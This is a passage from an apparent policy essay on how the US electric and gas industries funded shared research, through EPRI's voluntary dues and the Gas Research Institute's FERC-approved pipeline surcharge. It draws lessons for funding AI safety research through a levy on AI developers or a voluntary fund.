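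Its managers recognised that few members would choose risky or long-term research, so they reserved about 12% of the budget for it, half for the business units and half for a separate strategic unit. On a budget of $300 million, the reserve would be $36 million. An AI safety fund that let developers choose projects would need a much larger reserve, because the main reason to have a common fund is to pay for research that no single developer wants.

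EPRI itself survived. EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute* describes it as working with more than 450 companies in 45 countries, with members that account for about 90% of electric utility revenue. But high membership is weak evidence of how much each member pays, or of how much of the money goes to research that all members share.

The industry had created EPRI to avoid a federal charge on electricity, but within 25 years some EPRI officials and utility managers had come to favour a compulsory charge. They suggested to GAO a small national fee on all electricity entering the transmission network, so that companies that paid for research would not be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

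### A surcharge on gas

The Gas Research Institute was at first funded under a stronger rule, a uniform surcharge on the gas that member pipelines carried between states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed the institute's programme and budget each year and approved the surcharge. The pipelines added it to their regulated rates and passed the money to the institute, which contracted out the research. FERC wanted a stable income for the institute and the broadest possible funding base.

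In the early 1990s the surcharge was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and supported a $200 million programme, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI proposes new R&D surcharge tied to market*. This may not have been the peak. If the surcharge supplied the whole sum, it was charged on about 13 trillion cubic feet of gas. A household using 100,000 cubic feet a year would have paid $1.51.

Large industrial customers objected to paying for research on gas appliances. A fertiliser maker that uses gas as a raw material gains little from a better home furnace and could lose if better furnaces increased demand for gas. In 1981 a federal appeals court accepted that research on using gas could save energy and keep rates down. But in 1989 it found that FERC had not adequately considered whether the research would benefit the customers paying for it within a reasonable time. The industrial customers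 also challenged FERC's response, and Wald's *The Process Gas Consumers Group* describes that case.

The surcharge was open to this challenge partly because it rested on FERC's authority over gas rates. A legislature that imposed a levy on AI developers to protect the public would not have to show that each developer's customers received benefits worth what they paid.

### Who paid when pipelines gave discounts

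FERC set a maximum rate that each pipeline could charge, but by the late 1980s many customers could demand a lower rate. The institute still charged each member pipeline a fixed share of its yearly costs, whether or not the pipeline collected the money from customers. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) explains that two pipelines, ANR and United, resigned from the institute because their shareholders were covering the shortfall.

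A settlement that FERC approved in 1993 let pipelines take discounts out of the surcharge before cutting their own rates, and pass on only the surcharge they collected. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical pipeline with a maximum rate of 50 cents per unit of gas plus a 1.5-cent surcharge. It assumes the pipeline's fixed obligation under the old rule also came to 1.5 cents per unit.

| Customer pays | Old rule: pipeline keeps | Old rule: institute gets | New rule: pipeline keeps | New rule: institute gets |
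|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5 cents | 50 cents | 1.5 cents | 50 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 50.5 cents | 49 cents | 1.5 cents | 50 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 49 cents | 47.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 49 cents | Nothing |

The new rule kept pipelines from losing money on the surcharge, but it shifted the risk to the institute and to customers who had no alternative supplier. If half the gas moved at discounts that wiped out the surcharge, customers for the other half would provide all of the institute's money. An appeals court upheld the arrangement in 1994 as a reasonable way to keep the institute going.

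A charge set as a percentage of revenue would have caused less trouble, because the amount due falls when the seller cuts its price. At a rate of 3%, a pipeline that cut its price from 50 cents to 40 would owe 1.2 cents instead of 1.5. AI companies also cut prices often, so a fixed charge per unit of use could take a growing share of their revenue.

### From a proposed permanent charge to none

In 1997 FERC concluded that voluntary funding would not sustain the research. The economist William Hogan, who sat on the institute's board, had warned about free riding. FERC proposed a permanent surcharge that every interstate pipeline, including those that did not belong to the institute, would have to collect without discounting it.

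This charge would have supported only "core" research with widely shared benefits, such as safety, environmental protection and basic science. Companies that wanted other projects would have paid for them voluntarily. The institute identified about $90 million of core projects in its 1997 programme and estimated the rest at $45 million to $70 million. The same division would suit AI safety. A levy would fund research that developers neglect, and voluntary payments would fund work that improves their products, though somebody would have to decide which projects belonged in each group.

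FERC never put its proposal into effect. In 1998 the industry and its customers agreed instead to reduce the surcharge over seven years and end it by 31 December 2004. FERC had argued a year earlier that voluntary funding was inadequate, but it approved the settlement and said it achieved the aim of a broad-based, voluntary system. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) reported that funding from industry and government would replace the surcharge.

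The Gas Research Institute combined with another research body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute. In July 2004, with the surcharge about to expire, the new institute asked for a replacement of 0.56 cents per unit. It expected this to raise $48 million a year for five years, less than a quarter of the early 1990s programme. The American Gas Association and the federal transportation department supported the request, according to *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004).

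Gas producers, industrial customers and state consumer advocates argued that the 1998 agreement had ruled this out. The Gas Technology Institute replied that it was a separate organisation and had never signed the agreement. In its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004), FERC rejected the request and enforced the deadline. Under the agreement, the surcharge would fall to zero after 2004 without a new deal, so its opponents only had to prevent one.

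The gas case is limited evidence against levies because pipelines could resign from the institute and, later, discount the surcharge to zero. Competing fuels did not carry the surcharge. FERC designed a charge that pipelines could not avoid, but nobody tested whether it would have survived competition.

### Applying the threat to AI developers

Frontier developers resemble the utilities of 1996 more than those of 1972. They compete for customers, and no regulator guarantees that they can recover their costs. If only some developers joined a voluntary fund, they could not easily raise prices to cover their dues, because customers could switch to a developer that had not joined. A levy on all developers would be easier to pass on to customers.

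Removing the threat of a levy is also worth less to each developer than the full levy, because the levy might not pass. Company C in the earlier example would owe $60 million a year under a 1% levy. If it saw a 30% chance that the levy would pass, its expected cost would be $18 million a year, and it might accept dues of up to that amount if paying them removed the threat completely. But if its rivals' contributions were enough to satisfy the legislature, C would avoid the levy without paying anything.

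Harris's promise did not solve this problem because it concerned the industry as a whole. A default levy that each developer could offset only with its own gifts, like the adaptation of Australia's charge, would solve it, but the levy would have to stay in force after the developers joined the fund. When utilities cut their dues in the 1990s, Congress was reducing its own spending on electricity research, and the utilities had little reason to fear that it would revive the 1972 tax.
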